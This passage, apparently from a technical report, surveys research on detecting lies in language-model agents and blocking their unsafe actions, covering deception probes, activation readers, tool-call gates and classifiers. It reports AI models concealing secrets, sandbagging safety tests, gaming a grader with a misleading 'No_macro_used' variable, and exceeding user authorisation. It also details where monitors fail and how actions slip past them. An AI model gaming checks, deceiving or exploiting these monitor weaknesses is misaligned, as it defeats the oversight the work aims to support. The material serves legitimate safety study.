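Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Each training example starts with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert the same factual statement as the model's response in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They discard the activations for the last five tokens, which leaves only those for "The blue whale is the...". Because this text is the same under both instructions, the probe has to distinguish the two cases by the instruction's effect on the activations.

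Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests, and reported AUROCs above 0.96. The AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Even a probe that ranks responses well is of little use if its threshold is badly placed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented the probe, which had been reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. They could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe judges a response by its average token score, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across responses. When the threshold was set from the averages, the catch rate on a role-playing test fell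 to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, and would have flagged more than 1% of the honest responses.

Cooney and his co-authors also tested whether such detectors work on models that learned to lie in training, rather than models instructed to lie. They fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 versions that each conceal something. One version treats its user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. For example, it uses the feminine form *allée* when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors on these models and, for comparison, on the original models when instructed to lie.

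| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe built on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to rank lies above honest answers, so part of the problem was again the threshold, which came from ordinary text. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well when the researchers prompted a model that hadn't been trained to lie to keep the secret about gender, which suggests that the training weakened the probe.

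A language model that read the chain of thought scored highest on the trained models, at 0.82, but the choice of test cases favoured it. To be sure that a model was lying, the researchers had to show that it believed the opposite of what it said, so they kept only runs in which the reasoning revealed the belief. This excluded the cases where a developer would most want a probe, those in which the reasoning doesn't reveal the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. They conclude that these tools may help auditors who also have other evidence, but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

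### When to call it a belief

A BDI agent's belief store counts as its beliefs because the program relies on it, but a probe's score doesn't count as a belief on those grounds. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a language model a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

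- **Accuracy:** The readings should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise they can't help explain why it performs well.
- **Coherence:** The readings should fit together. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result.
- **Uniformity:** The same method of reading should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
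- **Use:** The model should rely on the representation in deciding what to write.

A probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reason. An early probe scored over 80% on common facts, but its training data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probe on some other negated sentences. Coherence alone doesn't prove that a probe detects truth either, because properties such as "most Westerners believe this" can be just as coherent.

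Use is the hardest criterion to test. In one experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, researchers ask a model whether a statement is true, alter the activations that supposedly encode its truth, and check whether the answer gets worse. This works for simple questions, but nobody knows in general how a model combines its beliefs with everything else it computes. A more accurate belief about rival offers would help the purchasing agent whether its goal was to inform the seller or to deceive it, but the agent would send quite different messages in each case.

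These criteria affect how a monitor can check whether an agent follows rational norms, such as having consistent beliefs. Suppose a probe gives a high score to both "a rival offered 90" and "no rival offered 90". The agent may have inconsistent beliefs, or the probe may be reading something other than belief. The failure on negated sentences makes the second explanation a serious possibility. Checking for inconsistent beliefs therefore requires first finding the agent's beliefs in its activations.

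If a representation had to be perfectly coherent to count as belief, no agent could have inconsistent beliefs, so no agent could break the norm of consistency. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this problem by requiring only enough coherence, as people do when they attribute beliefs to each other. A developer could first confirm that a probe handles negation and rewording on plain facts that the model surely knows. An inconsistency about rival offers would then be better evidence that the agent had broken the norm. The developer would also need to confirm that the probe is accurate on easy questions before using it to find false beliefs on hard ones.

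The four criteria don't address whether a probe has detected an intention. The deception probe learns to distinguish which instruction the model has received, but a model can receive an instruction without adopting a plan. To call the detected state an intention, a researcher would need evidence that it guides what the model does next and, on Bratman's account, that it lasts until the model has a reason to drop it.

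### Whether probes for truth generalise

Researchers have tested uniformity more than the other criteria, with mixed results. The negation problem depends partly on which layer the probe is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at every layer. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but up to layer 10 they misclassified almost all negated statements, scoring true ones as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled both kinds of statement. Testing the probes only on simple statements would not have revealed this difference.

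Transfer between subjects is less reliable. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers carried over among three sets of factual questions but generally failed on new tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found good transfer among five types of truth, but probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to those types, and probes trained on a kind of inverted lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28, well below chance. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, so the model does seem to have a general pattern for truth that training on a single type may miss.

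More capable models may be easier to read. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the patterns for plain statements and for statements in general become more alike as models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues found that all their detectors improved with capability across 31 models, although only for lies the models were instructed to tell.

The most worrying failures involve properties that usually accompany truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses. Most probes did well when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. But a probe could succeed in that test by detecting the instruction to play a character, so the researchers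 also tested the probes on true and false answers that followed the same instruction.

Another of their tests separated whether a response is true from whether it follows the formatting instruction. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The response "(13)" is correct but uses the wrong brackets, while "[11]" is wrong but follows the instruction. The table shows AUROCs for telling true answers from false ones with Llama 3.3 70B.

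| Probe | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe that scores near zero in the last column consistently classifies the obedient wrong answer as the true one. This would be a serious fault in a monitor for the purchasing agent. If the firm has told the agent to get the lowest price by any means, lying to the seller is obedient, and such a probe might score the lie as honest.

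The new probe's training set includes questions that the model has been told to answer incorrectly, so that obeying means giving a false answer. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore expected, but its improvement on the characters is better evidence because it was not trained on them. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other misleading properties remain. On one of the other models, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such properties but only 0.171 on the characters under a shared instruction.

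Their study counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character it is playing would believe the statement. That makes sense for protecting users from false information. But it differs from the norm "do not assert what you believe to be false", at least if a model can take on a character's beliefs. A probe that accurately detects violations of one norm may therefore be wrong about the other.

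Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception has too many forms for one probe. They trained 2,000 probes on a small model, Gemma 2 9B, and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Over ten tests, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each test after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. For lies about known facts under pressure, instructions about that kind of dishonesty raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. A firm that wants to catch invented offers should probably train a probe on invented offers, and not assume that it will also catch evasive answers.

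### Putting activations into words

A probe answers only one question, which someone has to choose in advance. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. Some of the roughly one million training examples were questions about the other model's instructions, and others involved predicting the words just before or after the activations. The oracles were then tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. For models that hint at a secret word but never say it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. For models that follow a hidden coded instruction, the success rates were 59% and 52%.

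A question can suggest its own answer, however. An oracle that is asked whether the agent is lying may guess from the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs no question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, measured by

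1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The researchers achieved scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Text can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries, then penalised the text for drifting too far.

Anthropic used the method in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one training run, Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros. It used a macro anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The texts described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model had not written anything like that. The system card for Mythos Preview has sections on the model's unspoken awareness of graders and of being tested.

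Fraser-Taliente and his co-authors measured awareness of being tested more systematically in Opus 4.6. They took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the text for any of them referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4% (two of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. Making the tests more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The measure is only relative, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. It can also miss awareness that is plain in the written reasoning, as it did in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail.

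The method can also provide evidence that the model uses the information described in the text. When Opus 4.6 began a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the text generated from its activations indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in that text to fit "mouse" instead, turned the edited text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. A planned rhyme is a modest intention, but this result is better evidence of one than a probe's score.

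The texts often contain false details, such as invented quotations and names of people who don't appear in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more reliable than specific ones, and that claims which recur across several tokens are more likely to be true. They established this for claims about the input, which anyone can check, and it may not hold for claims about what the model believes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that some of the content comes from the copy that writes the text and not from the model under study. When an activation oracle read the same activations, only a minority of the concepts in its answers also appeared in the autoencoder's. An auditor who reads that the purchasing agent "knows the offer is invented" has a lead, but would need other evidence before calling it a violation.

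### Probes in production

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes under the conditions of a public service, and their findings informed the probes that now run on Gemini. The tested probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not the model's beliefs. The results therefore provide little evidence about lie detection, but a lie detector would face many of the same engineering problems.

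Length was the worst of these. The researchers trained on short requests, then hid attacks among several code repositories in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores only, with the attention probe's weights | 0.0% | 43.97% |
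| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Averaging the scores across a long prompt can hide a few high ones. If 50 tokens score 10 and the other 899,950 score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking only the highest scores can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that might score high. Averaging over short stretches avoids both problems fairly well. Training on long prompts also works, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Monitoring the purchasing agent could be difficult for the same reason if it told a single lie in months of correspondence.

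Other changes remained hard. The probe in the last row, which the researchers chose for further tests, missed 8.58% of short attacks but 26.25% of attacks spread over several conversation turns. It missed 42.46% of those that another model had disguised as part of a story.

The researchers then paired the probe with a language model. The probe classified clear cases by itself, and requests with middling scores went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending on about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, at around a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, though the margins of error were wide.

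### When violations are rare

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The same arithmetic applies to lies. Suppose a probe catches 95% of violations, raises false alarms on 1% of honest runs, and the purchasing agent lies in one run in 1,000. In 100,000 runs:

- The agent lies in 100 runs, and the probe flags 95 of them.
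- It is honest in 99,900 runs, and the probe flags 999 of them.

The probe flags 1,094 runs, of which 95, or about 9%, are real violations. In general, if p is the share of runs with a violation, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

When violations are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the catch rate. Using the corrected catch rate of 73.2% from the role-playing test lowers the share of flags that are real violations only from 9% to 7%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to 49%.

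Running a second check on the flagged runs also raises the share of flagged runs that are real violations. Suppose this check has the same error rates as the probe, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's. It confirms about 90 of the 95 real violations and only 10 of the 999 false alarms, so 90% of the runs flagged by both checks are real violations. The second check misses about five violations that the probe caught, but it adds little work because it covers only about 1% of the runs.

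Most of this gain depends on the two checks making independent errors. Two probes trained on similar data may both flag role-play as deception. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 false alarms would remain, and only 15% of the confirmed flags would be real.

A monitor that reads the chain of thought is more likely to make different mistakes from the probe, since it works from different evidence. But suppose the agent leaves half of its lies out of its written reasoning, and the monitor flags those no more often than honest runs. If the firm acts only when both the probe and the monitor flag a run, about 82% of the runs it acts on will contain lies, but it will catch only 46 of the 100 lies and miss nearly all of those left out of the reasoning, which the probe was added to catch. The firm would do better to use the monitor to decide which of the probe's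 flagged runs a person should review first, and still have someone review the rest.

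## Blocking and steering language-model agents as they act

A check that stops a language-model agent from breaking a norm has to run before each action, as the guards for BDI agents do. Developers can place the check outside the model, where it examines only the proposed action, or have it read the model's activations. They can also change the activations directly or train the model to apply the norm itself.

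### Rules for tool calls

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "send this email to this address". Ordinary software then carries out the request. A gate between the model and that software can examine every call, provided the agent has no other way to act.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for programming such gates. This rule is for an agent with access to a bank account:

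```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before each transfer, the gate checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family (the exclamation mark means "not"). If so, the user must approve the payment. Other rules can stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have the model reconsider. Somebody has to write the family test as an ordinary function, and the rule works only if that function has an accurate list of relatives.

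One test used a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of these instructions, depending on the type of hazard. Adding rules reduced this to zero but also lowered its success on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds, while an average run took 10 to 25 seconds. A rule that asks for the user's approval also adds the time the user takes to answer.

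False alarms were more common when Wang and colleagues tested an agent that writes and runs code. Their rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of these, about one in six, to be harmless. They had asked the agent for risky programs, so the share of false alarms could be much higher in ordinary work, where few programs are dangerous.

They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. About 96% of the robot actions these rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous ones. One rule did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Another banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

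### Policies that take earlier steps into account

Many norms depend on what has already happened. For example, an agent may need to look up an order before cancelling it, or get the customer's consent before charging a card. Several systems from 2026 therefore keep a record of the run and check each new call against it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results, and the possible dependencies among them. FORGE's policy language guarantees that every check ends with a verdict. When FORGE blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason.

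A general-purpose assistant also needs different rules for different tasks. Sending money is appropriate if the user asks to refund "the person who sent me money last week", but not if the user wants a summary of their inbox. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a new policy for each task. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list recent transactions first, and then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. The model that writes the policy is given the user's request and the tools' documentation, but no emails or web pages, so text that the agent reads later can't change the rules.

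Agents constrained by Sapien completed at most a few percent fewer tasks than unconstrained ones. Tiffany and colleagues calculated that if an attacker fully controlled the agent, the policies would rule out 93–95% of attacks on one set of tasks and 62–85% on another with longer tasks. If the user's request is vague, the policy will be broad and may permit harmful actions. Sapien also can't make an agent finish its work, a limit that Schneider proved for guards that can only halt a program.

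Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, went furthest in proving that the gate itself works. A LeanGuard policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the gate allows a call exactly when

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check fails with an error)

The last condition means missing or garbled data leads to a refusal. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove that their program implements this definition for every policy and history. They tested it on customer-service tasks and, separately, on tasks in which attackers tried to misdirect the agent.

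| Test | Measure | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 |
| Customer service | Tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Attacks, read-only policy | Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attacks, read-only policy | Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The small drop in completed customer-service tasks could be due to chance. The large drop in the last row comes mostly from the policy, which let agents read records but not change them. In the telecom part of that test, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the success rate stayed at about 75%.

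When LeanGuard refuses a call, its message to the agent names the broken rule and suggests a remedy, such as asking the customer to confirm. These messages reduced the number of blocked calls to 719, from 983 with bare refusals. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a search for small corrections that the policy would allow, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found one, usually within a few milliseconds, for 88 of the 252 refusals that a change to the call's details could fix. They tested the search on recorded runs, so no agent has yet used its suggestions.

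Gates can also help agents succeed. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), short checks on a call's details and the state of the database raised task success by blocking changes that would have made the task impossible. Generic rules, which aren't written for a particular job, can be much more disruptive. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which such rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

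LeanGuard's proof takes the policy as given. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that developers typically have a language model translate ordinary language into formal rules and don't validate the result. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) adds that agent gates depart from the classical theory of enforcement, partly because the tests in their rules may be fallible and the agent's actions may be irreversible.

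Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee covers "the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning". For the purchasing agent, a gate of this kind could allow a claim about a rival's offer only if the agent has received an email quoting that price. It would allow the claim in run A and block it in run B. But this norm uses what the agent has received as a proxy for what it believes, so the gate would block an honest agent that had misread an email and allow an agent to repeat an offer it believed was forged. The gate would also need to recognise claims about rivals in free text. Sapien gives such questions to a second language model, which can make mistakes.

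### Using activations to decide when to block

A gate can also read the model's internal state. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

1. While the model writes its answer, a linear probe scores the activations at each token. The system smooths these scores over recent tokens, so that one unusual token doesn't trigger it.
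2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second language model, which reads both the request and the answer so far. The system then combines the two scores and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The formula for the combined score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

where positive scores suggest harm. Suppose that the system blocks anything above 0 and the classifier gives a score of −3. If the probe's score is 2, the total is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the answer continues. If the probe's score is 4, the total is 0.85, and the system blocks the answer even though the classifier considered it harmless. A strong signal in the activations can therefore outweigh innocent-looking text, which couldn't happen if the system required both checks to flag the answer.

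During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The system ultimately refused 0.05% of requests. That figure includes justified refusals, so the rate of mistaken ones is at most 0.05%. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A "serious weakness" is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.

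| Design | Computing cost relative to the oldest | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

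The clearest advantage of using activations is that it takes less compute. The figures for weaknesses are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the differences between the last three designs may be due to chance. However, Cunningham and colleagues also found that, on recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This suggests that a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes, which is desirable when combining two checks.

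This gate looks for dangerous content, which people can recognise by reading the answer. A gate against lying could use the same design, with a deception probe in the first stage, and stop the purchasing agent's message before it was sent. But the deception probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did little better than chance on models that had learned during training to lie. A gate built on such a probe would either let most lies through or block many honest messages.

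### A gate that never sees the agent's reasoning

Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each command or edit, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a language-model classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as "reasoning-blind by design". It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool results.

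Auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit files within the project, where the user can review the changes later, without checking with the classifier. For every other action, the classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is told to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and on invented attempts to leak data.

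| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% represents about nine cases, so the true rate is uncertain. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't approved overwriting the project's history.

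When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task, so a mistaken refusal usually means only that the agent has to try again. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used tasks that deliberately left the extent of the user's permission unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. It missed some harmful actions because they were file edits, which bypass the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it examined. These cases were much harder than average, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. It suggests that the classifier's weakness in judging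 consent has a large effect when consent is the main thing in doubt.

Human reviewers may do worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests blocked only about 5%. The commands were easier to judge than the ambiguous ones in the independent test, and the testers had grown used to clicking "approve", so the experiment does not compare auto mode with careful reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

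The classifier improved when it had more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. After Anthropic made changes of this kind, the classifier's miss rate on simulated attacks by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also made some actions impossible to approve in auto mode, including sending secrets outside the user's systems, but the classifier still has to recognise such an action to block it.

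### Whether a gate should read the reasoning

Anthropic's main argument for hiding the agent's messages from the classifier is that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision. The agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that the files were definitely its own. An agent that believed these claims would be just as persuasive as one that was lying. In most of the cases Anthropic worried about, the agent was trying to help, so its reasoning would not have revealed a bad intention.

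Anthropic also tested letting the classifier read the agent's messages and the tool results, and it did worse on the unauthorised actions. Because the test added both at once, it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic instead withheld the user's messages along with the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

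The argument for reading an agent's reasoning is that some violations are visible only there. A classifier like Anthropic's couldn't distinguish run A from run B because it wouldn't receive even the tool results, including any emails that might support the purchasing agent's claim. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit for its own agent. If the user hasn't named a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

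The choice of design should depend on the norm being enforced. Whether the user authorised a payment depends on what the user said, and the agent's opinion adds little. But a gate against lying needs some evidence of what the agent believes. Anthropic describes its classifier and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary. The classifier can block a harmful action even if the agent hides its reasons, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless.

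A firm could use one check that judges the action without seeing the agent's reasoning and a second that reads the reasoning, and let either one block the action. If the second check wrongly approved an action because of the agent's reasoning, the firm would be no worse off than with the first check alone. However, adding the second check would cause more false alarms. If the first check blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the second blocks 1%, together they block up to 1.4%.

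### Limiting the activations themselves

The gates above block the model's output without changing its computation. Researchers can also alter the model's activations as it runs, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did in *The Assistant Axis* to keep models in their usual role as helpful assistants.

The Assistant Axis is a direction v in a model's activations. To find it, researchers had three open-weight models play up to 275 characters, such as a pirate, a ghost and a consultant, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. The further a model's activations h lie along v, the more the model behaves like its usual self. Models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding but drifted away from it in emotional conversations and in discussions about their own nature.

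"Activation capping" stops this drift by setting a minimum value τ along the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie along v. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. The part of the activations perpendicular to v stays the same. Lu and colleagues applied this at every token in 8 neighbouring layers of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and in 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant responses.

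The researchers tested the method on 1,100 prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character and then request something harmful. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the prompts produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a reduction of this size they would still do so roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The researchers also chose the layers and the value of τ based on results from these same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

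In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. The unmodified model told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, the model answered more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour.

Capping guarantees that the measurement never falls below τ in the chosen layers, but this doesn't rule out harmful behaviour, which is what the norm is about, because the two are only loosely related. When Qwen played an angel and a demon, both roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses. The correlation between a model's position on the axis and its later rate of harmful responses was between 0.39 and 0.52.

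This method would probably not stop the purchasing agent from lying. Negotiating over valves is an ordinary task that would tend to keep the model in its assistant role, and an obedient assistant may lie if its user wants the lowest price. A developer would need to find a direction that controls honesty in particular and show that changing it alters what the model asserts. How well capping works on the most capable models is also unclear, because Lu and colleagues tested it only on smaller models that did not reason in writing before answering.

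### Training norms into the agent's reasoning

Gates and caps act on a model from outside its own deliberation. A developer can instead train the model to recall a norm and apply it while it reasons. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced an early version of this for the o1 family of models. The training had four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any data about safety.
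2. Give the model the relevant safety rules along with each request, and collect answers whose chains of thought refer to those rules.
3. Remove the rules from the requests and train the model on the collected examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, with rewards from another model that can read the rules.

Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sounded suspicious. In OpenAI's sample of o1's reasoning, the model decodes a disguised request, goes through the relevant policy and refuses.

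The method makes it harder for a monitor to use the model's reasoning as evidence of why it acted. Step 3 trains the model to write chains of thought that refer to the rules, so it might learn to mention the right rule even when the rule has little influence on its answer. Intervention tests, like those OpenAI later used to measure monitorability, could help check for this. For example, a researcher could edit the rule in the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

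Anthropic's approach relies more on explanation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, including to generate examples and rank responses. The constitution replaced a list of separate principles because Anthropic had concluded that models need to understand why certain behaviour matters. The Decoder gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions. Anthropic argues that training on such a rule could teach Claude to care more about ticking boxes than about helping the person. The constitution keeps rigid rules only for a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons.

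A model trained this way resembles the norm-aware BDI agents that weigh norms against their goals. It can apply a norm to cases nobody foresaw. For example, a model that understands why lying is wrong might avoid statements that are true but misleading, such as the purchasing agent's remark about competing suppliers, which the simple guard allowed. It could also make justified exceptions that a rigid rule would prevent.

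But training doesn't remove the forbidden options. A language model chooses each word by assigning a probability to every word it could write next, and training lowers the probability of a lie without making it zero. Suppose the purchasing agent lies in one message in 10,000 and sends 1,000 messages a day. If each message is independent of the others, the chance of at least one lie is about 10% in a day and 95% in a month. An unusual situation could also raise the rate well above what the firm saw in testing. A programmer can read and change a norm's priority in a BDI agent, but nobody can look up how much weight the norm against lying carries in a language model.

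This applies even to the absolute prohibitions in Claude's constitution, which depend on training to take effect. For weapons, Anthropic therefore trains Claude to refuse and has also developed the Constitutional Classifiers to block a dangerous answer if Claude starts to write one anyway.

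## Who may see an agent's internal state and what they may do with it

A firm that runs a BDI purchasing agent can inspect the agent's belief store to check whether the agent believed what it told the seller. A firm that rents a language model usually can't make the equivalent check, because the model runs on the developer's machines and the developer decides how much of its reasoning and activations to share.

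| Party | What it can normally see |
|---|---|
| Developer | Full reasoning, activations and logs, if it keeps them |
| Firm that rents the model | Messages, tool calls and results, sometimes a summary of the reasoning |
| Firm that runs an open-weight model itself | Everything the model writes and computes |
| User | Answers, often with a summary of the reasoning |
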